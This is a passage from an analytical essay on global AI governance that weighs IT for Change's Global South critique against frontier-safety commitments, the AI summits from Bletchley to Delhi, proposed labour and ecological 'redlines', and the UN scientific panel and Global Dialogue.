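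The essay calls the Seoul commitments "empty promises that did not see the light of day". The second half is wrong. Four more companies joined after Seoul, and by December 2025 twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, by METR's count. Of those twelve, nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, while IBM and Samsung had produced narrower documents. Of the five signatories the essay names, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had published frameworks before it appeared, and Zhipu had not.

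The word "empty" is easier to defend. The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks companies' promises, found shortly after the deadline that most signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept their commitments. A year later, Anthropic weakened its framework, one of the oldest. Its original policy, which predated Seoul, had committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* dates a substantially revised version to 24 February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped the pledge to pause. One executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic lists three further versions by 26 May.

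According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also suggested that competition kept any single company from slowing down without regulation. Gurumurthy and Chami reach much the same conclusion about voluntary restraint, but they blame the companies' power and pursuit of profit.

An outside review of one of Anthropic's risk reports gives more reason for distrust. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low. METR (2026) said in May that it expected Anthropic to amend the public version.

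METR's reviewers worked partly from non-public material that Anthropic shared, so even this check depended on the company's cooperation. A government without the same access could not have repeated it in full.

The review supports IT for Change's distrust of company assurances, but weakens its case for treating frontier risk as a distraction. METR found the gaps because it took the risk seriously enough to examine the evidence. A regulator who considered the dangers of automated research too speculative would have had no reason to examine it.

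GovAI describes the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, which gives their own promises legal force in California. This goes further than the corporate voluntarism Gurumurthy and Chami describe. Still, each company sets its own thresholds under SB 53, and the law's framework requirement concerns catastrophic risks. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's 186-page report of August 2026 introduces three threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Data ownership and data labellers' pay are not among them.

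### Present harms and the Delhi summit

The Bletchley summit's record is some evidence against the claim that a focus on frontier risk leaves no room for other concerns. Participants said that work on frontier risks was "not mutually exclusive" with work on existing harms, according to the UK Government's summary. They also discussed developing countries' limited access to the technology needed to build AI. One roundtable described societal risks as an existential threat to democracy, human rights and equality, and another warned that power could become concentrated as it has on the internet.

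Putting something in a summary takes little commitment, however, and four of the summit's five objectives concerned frontier risk or safety research. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners together announced £80 million for responsible AI in Africa, while Britain's own frontier AI taskforce had £100 million.

The later summits are a better test of whether the focus on frontier risk had been keeping data, labour and market power off the agenda. If it had, these subjects should have received more attention once frontier risk was no longer central. In a sense they did, since the Paris summit called for reducing inequalities and giving developing countries more help to build AI capacity, and Delhi went further. But neither summit produced binding rules on who owns data or computing power.

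Gurumurthy and Chami's own history suggests why structural inequality was neglected. They describe corporate lobbying that diluted the EU's AI Act, US tariff threats against Brazil and India over their digital rules, and host governments that wanted investment and feared a diplomatic failure. They say the Paris summit brought France US$100 billion in private investment, and see a similar bargain in Delhi. These pressures would obstruct economic reform even if nobody had ever worried about existential risk. The essay therefore explains the neglect better than the brief does.

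The South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, took a more favourable view of the Delhi summit, the first of the series in the Global South. In *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), Aishwarya Narayanan and Danish credit the summit with putting developing countries' needs at the centre of the discussion. By March 2026, 92 countries had signed the summit's declaration, which has seven themes, including shared access to AI resources, skills and energy-efficient systems. The declaration also takes note of a charter on wider access to basic AI resources.

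In the separate New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, companies promised to help governments understand how people use AI and to improve tests of how well models work across languages and cultures. Neither promise deals with weapons or loss of control, so "frontier" meant something different in Delhi than it had in Seoul. Progress is checked through a voluntary reporting scheme.

Narayanan and Danish concede that the declaration's language is aspirational. They hope the UN will give it substance through a new scientific panel, whose 40 members the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2, and the new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and others. Gurumurthy and Chami also have hopes for the Dialogue, but they wanted India to use the summit to build a coalition of states committed to digital sovereignty. The two pairs agree on what the Delhi summit produced and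 differ mainly on how much a first step should achieve.

The size of the economic gap supports the harsher judgement. According to the essay, Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's data centre capacity, and in some countries a single AI chip can cost 60 to 75 per cent of annual output per person. A charter that governments merely note will not narrow that gap. The UN Secretary-General called in Delhi for a US$3 billion fund to help developing countries with skills, data and computing. Even if fully funded, it would equal about 3 per cent of the investment the essay attributes to the Paris summit.

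### Safety institutes in the South

No critic seems to have answered IT for Change by name. The closest reply comes from authors in the Global South who share its complaint about exclusion but want a larger part in AI safety. Podar, Baffour and colleagues wrote *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide* (2025) for the youth advocacy group Encode before the Paris summit. Nine of the eleven authors represented branches outside the United States, from Ghana to Bangladesh. The paper suggested that Southern governments might be missing from the summits because they had no invitation, lacked the resources to contribute, or saw little on the agenda that concerned them.

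Their first request was for the Global South to have AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test models and study their risks. They wanted a feasibility study within six months and implementation plans within two years. They argued that companies will exploit countries with weak rules, much as rich countries shipped toxic waste to poorer ones in the 1980s and 1990s, a trade that led to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste. This argument concerns unequal power as much as technology, and it gives the South its own reason to care about safety testing.

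The Centre for Communication Governance, one of IT for Change's partners in the Delhi roundtable, has also taken the idea seriously. Its *Exploring AISIs for the Global South* maps existing and planned AI safety institutes in eleven jurisdictions, including India, Brazil and Kenya, to draw lessons for new ones. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South* covers the launch of a Global South AI Safety Research Network, where speakers gave examples of failures that Northern tests miss. A model had translated a local expression for a pregnant woman's waters breaking as "thrown away water", and farm-advice tools that speak in a male voice might worsen violence against women. DAWN and IT for Change's feminist working group could have raised the second example. Both examples conflict with the brief's view that safety competes with the South's concerns.

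A safety institute in Nairobi or Delhi would not change who owns the models, and it would depend on companies for access to them. Podar and colleagues also want Northern governments to support the new institutes through partnerships, which could leave the North with much of the influence. IT for Change has good reason to worry about both. But its proposed baselines, the conditions that must hold wherever companies make or use AI, would also need enforcing, and for that governments would need staff with the skill and legal authority to inspect AI systems.

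## The rules IT for Change proposes instead, 2023 to 2026

IT for Change took about three years to turn its critique of AI governance into a list of rules. An early step was *Reframing AI Governance through a Political Economy Lens*, a paper that Gurumurthy and Bharthur (2023) wrote for the UN technology envoy, whose office was preparing the first meeting of the advisory body on AI. The paper built on a roundtable that IT for Change held in Amsterdam that June with the Transnational Institute, a research and advocacy group.

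That spring, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute had asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. IT for Change's report on the meeting, *Roundtable on Reframing AI Governance through a Political Economy Lens*, dismissed the proposed pause as "reactionary" and "not useful", and said more inclusive design would not be enough either. It called for a "structural justice approach" that would reform institutions at several levels, but that phrase was too vague for a regulator to apply.

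### Computing power and trade secrets

The proposals became more concrete in 2024, when Brazil chaired the G20 and IT for Change wrote for the T20, the network of think tanks that advises the G20. *Governing Computational Infrastructure for Strong and Just AI Economies*, published by T20 Brasil, deals with the chips and data centres that AI needs. It puts the cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra at about US$630 million, and notes that the largest model trained in a university used less than 1 per cent of the computing power of the largest in industry. Poor countries may fall far behind if they don't invest in computing, but investing takes money from health and education for a project that may fail.

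The brief recommends that governments share the cost through regional facilities and use competition policy to separate the sale of chips from the software that runs on them. It also proposes compensation for communities affected by data centres and limits on the energy and water available to very large centres.

The brief's most contentious proposal is to prohibit mechanisms that would let a government remotely monitor or shut down a cluster of AI chips, unless countries agree to them. Some American policy researchers had suggested building such mechanisms into the chips. The brief argues that they would let one government disable another's AI systems and push every region to build its own chips at great expense. It makes an exception for narrow agreements on dangerous activities such as developing autonomous weapons.

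This position is reasonable, and more useful to people worried about frontier risk than it first appears. A treaty limiting the most dangerous models would need a means of verification, and the same exception could cover it if Southern governments had helped to write the terms. The brief's doubts about scale look weaker now. It cited "strong doubts in the industry" that larger models would keep improving, and called this an ideal moment to reconsider the spending, but models have since become far more capable, with the help of much more computing power.

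A companion brief from IT for Change and Data Privacy Brasil, also published by T20 Brasil, argues that companies use trade secret protection to withhold aggregate data that smaller firms and public bodies could use. Unlike patents and copyrights, this protection can last as long as the owner keeps the information secret. The brief proposes a UN framework for data governance and closer scrutiny of trade secrets by competition authorities, and it criticises trade agreements that stop governments from demanding source code.

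The brief also cites the American case of Eric Loomis, whom a judge sentenced to six years in prison after seeing a software rating of his risk of reoffending. Loomis could not examine how the software worked because the developer treated it as a trade secret. The brief's complaint about this secrecy is valid, but the brief goes too far in attributing the sentence to the rating, since Wisconsin's supreme court accepted that the judge had other grounds.

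The brief concedes that large companies might leave countries that force them to share data. It argues that other companies could then grow if public policy supported them, and cites Lagos, where Uber first refused to share trip data with the government but later agreed. However, Lagos is one of Africa's largest cities, and a company would find it much easier to leave a small country.

### Regenerative AI

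By 2025 IT for Change also aimed to describe the AI it wanted to see. On 31 October and 1 November it brought more than sixty researchers, technologists, labour organisers and policy specialists to Bengaluru for an official preliminary event of the Delhi summit. Germany's Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung was a partner, and the European Commission supported it.

The resulting report, by Shobhit S., Nayyar and Vaidya, *Towards Regenerative AI*, uses "regenerative AI" for systems that serve local economies and public purposes within ecological limits. IT for Change then drew up a statement for others to endorse, *ReGenAI*, which calls for a "New Deal for the AI Economy" with four aims:

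- Meaningful and dignified work, which includes due process for workers managed by algorithms and a say in how employers introduce AI.
- Diversified economies, which would use antitrust law and domestic productive capacity to make room for more kinds of AI business.
- Pluralistic knowledge societies, in which communities help to create and govern AI tools and have a claim on the knowledge that goes into them.
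- Planetary flourishing, which means deliberate limits on AI as well as accountability for its environmental costs.

IT for Change has built software that helps English teachers in Kerala's government schools assess pupils' speech, according to *Assessing the AI Moment from a Global South Perspective*, its list of its work on AI. The software runs on school desktops without an internet connection, and IT for Change plans to make it free and open source. A small number of schools have tried it, and the organisation describes the results as encouraging. The project shows that useful AI can be modest and local, but not that the same approach would work for a general-purpose model.

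### From baselines to redlines

The four aims are too broad to be rules. IT for Change and its partners tried to make them more specific at the Delhi roundtable on 18 February 2026, where more than 40 participants worked in groups on markets, labour, ecology and democracy. Shobhit S. and Sanjay set out the results in their April brief.

Discussions of AI "red lines" usually concern uses that governments should ban, such as designing weapons of mass destruction. Shobhit S. and Sanjay extend the term to the conditions under which companies make AI. Their baselines, or minimum conditions, apply at every stage, from mining minerals to deploying the finished system. A breach of a baseline crosses a redline when it makes the system, or the way a company produces it, unacceptable. A harmless translation app could cross a redline because of how its developer treated workers.

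The brief contains 29 redlines. The market redlines would forbid exclusive control over computing power or data where it shuts out new companies, as well as "killer acquisitions", in which a large firm buys a promising rival to eliminate it. The ecological redlines would prohibit data centres that lack the free, prior and informed consent of affected communities. The democracy redlines would ban predictive policing, the military use of civilian AI systems, and platform designs that encourage the spread of harmful or polarising content.

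The Delhi meeting included groups from both North and South, and groups concerned with AI safety as well as justice. The co-organisers included the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and The Future Society, which had helped to lead a 2025 global call for red lines against AI's most severe risks. IT for Change's programme for the 2023 Amsterdam meeting had also listed an Ada Lovelace Institute researcher. Two participants in Delhi came from Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group whose founder, Urvashi Aneja, opened the launch of the Global South AI Safety Research Network two days later, Digital Watch reported.

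### One data-labelling contract

The labour rules are the most developed. To see how they would work, suppose an American company wants a model to recognise violent videos. It hires a data-training firm, which passes the work to a subcontractor in a small Indian town. The subcontractor pays women by the task to watch and label the videos.

The baseline on disclosure requires a traceable record of where the labour came from, who subcontracted it and what conditions people worked under. The American company would have to know about the women in the small town and make their conditions public. If it could not provide verifiable disclosure for the whole system, the corresponding redline would bar it from deploying the model. Such a record would have helped the women in IT for Change's earlier microwork study, some of whom had little idea what their tasks were for.

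Suppose the subcontractor underpays the women and closes. Under joint and several liability, each company in the chain is responsible for the full amount, so the women could claim their unpaid wages from the American company without finding the subcontractor's owners. Calling the women freelancers would not help any of the three firms, because the brief extends labour rights to everyone who works on AI production, whatever their contract.

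The redline here is weaker than its baseline because it bars lead firms only from passing on "all responsibility" to intermediaries. The American company could comply with the redline by accepting a token share while breaching the baseline, and the brief does not explain what would happen then.

The women would also need protection from the videos. The baseline calls for limits on exposure, monitoring, psychological care and a right to refuse harmful tasks without losing their livelihood. The redline would prohibit the model if it depended on exposing the women to traumatic material without enforceable safeguards.

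The threat of a ban gives companies a strong reason to comply, since losing a product would cost far more than a fine over one contract. But it also makes it hard to match the penalty to the violation. A large model may depend on hundreds of labelling contracts, and Shobhit S. and Sanjay don't specify whether a violation by one subcontractor is enough for a ban or whether the company could correct the problem and continue. A workable law would need to answer both questions.

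Enforcement in the country where the women work could also fail because companies can move the work elsewhere. The brief itself reports that Meta moved content moderation from Kenya to Ghana, under similar conditions, after litigation and publicity. Rules in the countries where companies sell AI would be harder to avoid. From December 2027, an EU law of this type will ban products made with forced labour from the EU market.

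### What the strictest rules would do

The ecological rules are less complete. One redline prohibits systems that exceed "defined ecological thresholds", but the brief never defines them. The first baseline under "Binding ecological limits" gives no figure or method and instead repeats an earlier baseline about community participation. A single global figure for water would not make sense, because a data centre that does little harm beside a large river could ruin a dry district. But Shobhit S. and Sanjay criticise the EU AI Act for failing to set absolute thresholds, and they neither set any themselves nor say who should.

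They don't name a body to enforce the bans either. A month later their coalition, the Global Digital Justice Forum, asked in its submission *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) for an "independent mechanism" to require risk assessments before deployment and audits afterwards. It also asked for the UN's human rights bodies to monitor AI. Those bodies can investigate and embarrass governments, but they cannot take a product off the market.

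The larger difficulty is that, by the brief's own account, the redlines would ban almost every large model now in use. The brief prohibits systems without verifiable disclosure of their labour conditions and energy, water and material use, and systems without an ecological assessment of their whole life cycle. It also says that reliable data of this kind does not exist, because companies' reports do not separate AI from their other operations. IT for Change dismissed the idea of a pause in AI development in 2023, yet these rules, if governments applied them at once, would stop far more than the open letter had asked companies to pause.

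The burden would fall unevenly. The United States or the EU could refuse a product and expect its maker to produce the records, but a small African country that did so might lose the product, along with any clinic software or farm-advice service built on it. Local developers could suffer more than Big Tech, since many adapt models that others trained and cannot reconstruct what labour and energy went into them. The Kerala software might have the same problem if it uses a speech model from elsewhere.

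A transition period and exemptions for small developers and public services would help. The rules could apply first to the largest companies and richest markets, which would put pressure on those best able to change the supply chain. The brief partly supports this approach by proposing that regulation vary with a system's use of resources, but its redlines include no such schedule.

### Catching up, with Chinese models

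These proposals rest on a belief that most of the world cannot catch up with the leading AI companies by competing on their terms. Shobhit S. and Sanjay write that these companies control infrastructure on a scale "impossible for most governments to replicate". Shobhit S. and colleagues describe many Southern countries as "downstream adopters" in value chains that American and Chinese firms dominate.

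This is correct for training the most advanced models. The UN Secretary-General's proposed US$3 billion fund would have paid for fewer than five training runs as expensive as that of Gemini Ultra, a 2023 model.

The best models with published weights are now Chinese, cost little to use, and are some months behind the leading American ones. A university or ministry with suitable computers can run one itself, train it further on a local language and keep sensitive data in the country. The developer can't switch off a downloaded copy or raise its price. The Oxford and New York researchers had warned that nobody can recall published weights, but for a country worried about dependence, this is a large part of the models' appeal.

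Song Haitao heads an AI research institute in Shanghai and sits on the UN's scientific panel. At the UN in July 2026, he argued that open models gave the Global South a technical path suited to local needs, according to a Chinese-language report for Xinhua (Wang and Chen, 2026). He also credited China with systematically helping developing countries build AI capacity. China has an obvious interest in this argument, though it could still be right.

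Open models reduce dependence but do not end it. A country still has to buy or rent chips, and it relies on a foreign developer for the next version, which may not be published. It also inherits the developer's choices about training data and which political subjects the model avoids. Some of the dependence moves from California to Hangzhou or Beijing, although a government that can choose between suppliers and keep a working copy has more bargaining power than one that rents access from a single company.

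The Global Digital Justice Forum calls open software, data and models "necessary, but not sufficient". It also wants public incentives and community control of data, which is sensible. It proposes a "CERN for AI", a network of research centres with a central hub and international public money, named after the European physics laboratory that member states fund together. The proposal builds on the regional computing idea of 2024, and would suit poor countries better than each trying to build a national champion. The Forum gives no budget, and admits that international public finance for development is in crisis.

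### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The Forum has taken most of these demands to the UN. Before the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue in August 2025, IT for Change and four other members of the coalition submitted a joint response on how both should work. They based it on the premise that AI is tied to existing economic power and labour relations. CADE's *Civil society submission calls for rights-based approach in global AI governance dialogue* reports that the Forum, in another submission, asked for the Dialogue to cover the whole life cycle of AI.

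*Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (Danish, 2026) names the panel's co-chairs as Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist, and Yoshua Bengio, who had led the scientific report begun at Bletchley. The panel's remit combines the two agendas, covering AI's opportunities and effects on development as well as its risks.

The twenty-year review of WSIS gave the coalition less than it wanted. In 2024, IT for Change and Data Privacy Brasil had urged the G20 to use the review to reconsider intellectual property in AI. The review's outcome in December 2025 made the IGF a permanent UN forum and led to an internal UN task force on financing. In its 2026 submission, the Forum asks the Dialogue to work with that task force, apparently because it sees the task force as a way to get public money for AI in the South. The Forum does not ask for enhanced cooperation,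 the cause with which IT for Change began.

Its central request is that the Dialogue recognise "common but differentiated responsibilities" as a "ground norm". The principle comes from environmental law and appears in the Rio Declaration and the UN climate convention, both from 1992. Under it, all countries share a duty to protect the climate, but those that have caused more of the damage and have more money and technology must do more. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 applied this strictly by setting binding emission targets only for industrialised countries. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country sets its own target, but rich countries must still provide finance.

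Applied to AI, the principle could require the countries that gained most from the industry to pay for computing and skills elsewhere and to accept stricter rules sooner. This would ease the brief's harshest effects, because a poor country would not have to enforce every redline at the same time as the United States. But the brief mentions the principle only in relation to AI infrastructure and its ecological effects, and the Forum doesn't use it to phase in the redlines.

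The climate analogy is limited because governments can measure past emissions in tonnes but have no comparable measure of what a country has taken through data or cheap labour. It also fits China poorly, since the climate convention treats China as a developing country, but China is one of the two leading powers in AI. The US Senate objected to Kyoto largely because it exempted China and other developing countries, and the US would probably object again. A list based on the size of a country's AI companies and computing capacity would be fairer than reusing the climate categories.

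The Forum also demanded at least half of the rotating speaking time for non-governmental participants, travel money for underrepresented groups, and a final summary that recorded disagreements. Because "non-governmental" includes corporations, some of that speaking time could go to them, and IT for Change had once argued that corporations should not sit as governments' equals. The Forum tried to guard against this by asking for separate consultations with civil society, since powerful voices can dominate a forum open to everyone.

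The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with about 1,500 delegates expected, according to the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily (2026). Its four themes were AI's opportunities and effects, capacity and the divide between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. The scientific panel presented a report it had written in three months. *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported wide support for closing the digital divide, protecting human rights and moving from abstract ethics to implementation. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for a global governance mechanism and said any future agreement must put safety first, especially for children.

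The Forum could welcome much of this language, but Xinhua reported no agreement on binding standards, a CERN for AI or differentiated responsibilities. Song told the meeting that Southern countries generally lack the capacity to assess AI systems, audit their safety and set standards. A government without that capacity could adopt all 29 redlines and still be unable to tell when a company had crossed one.

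IT for Change does not seem to have published an assessment of the meeting, and its list of AI work had no entry on it by mid-July. The next Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027.
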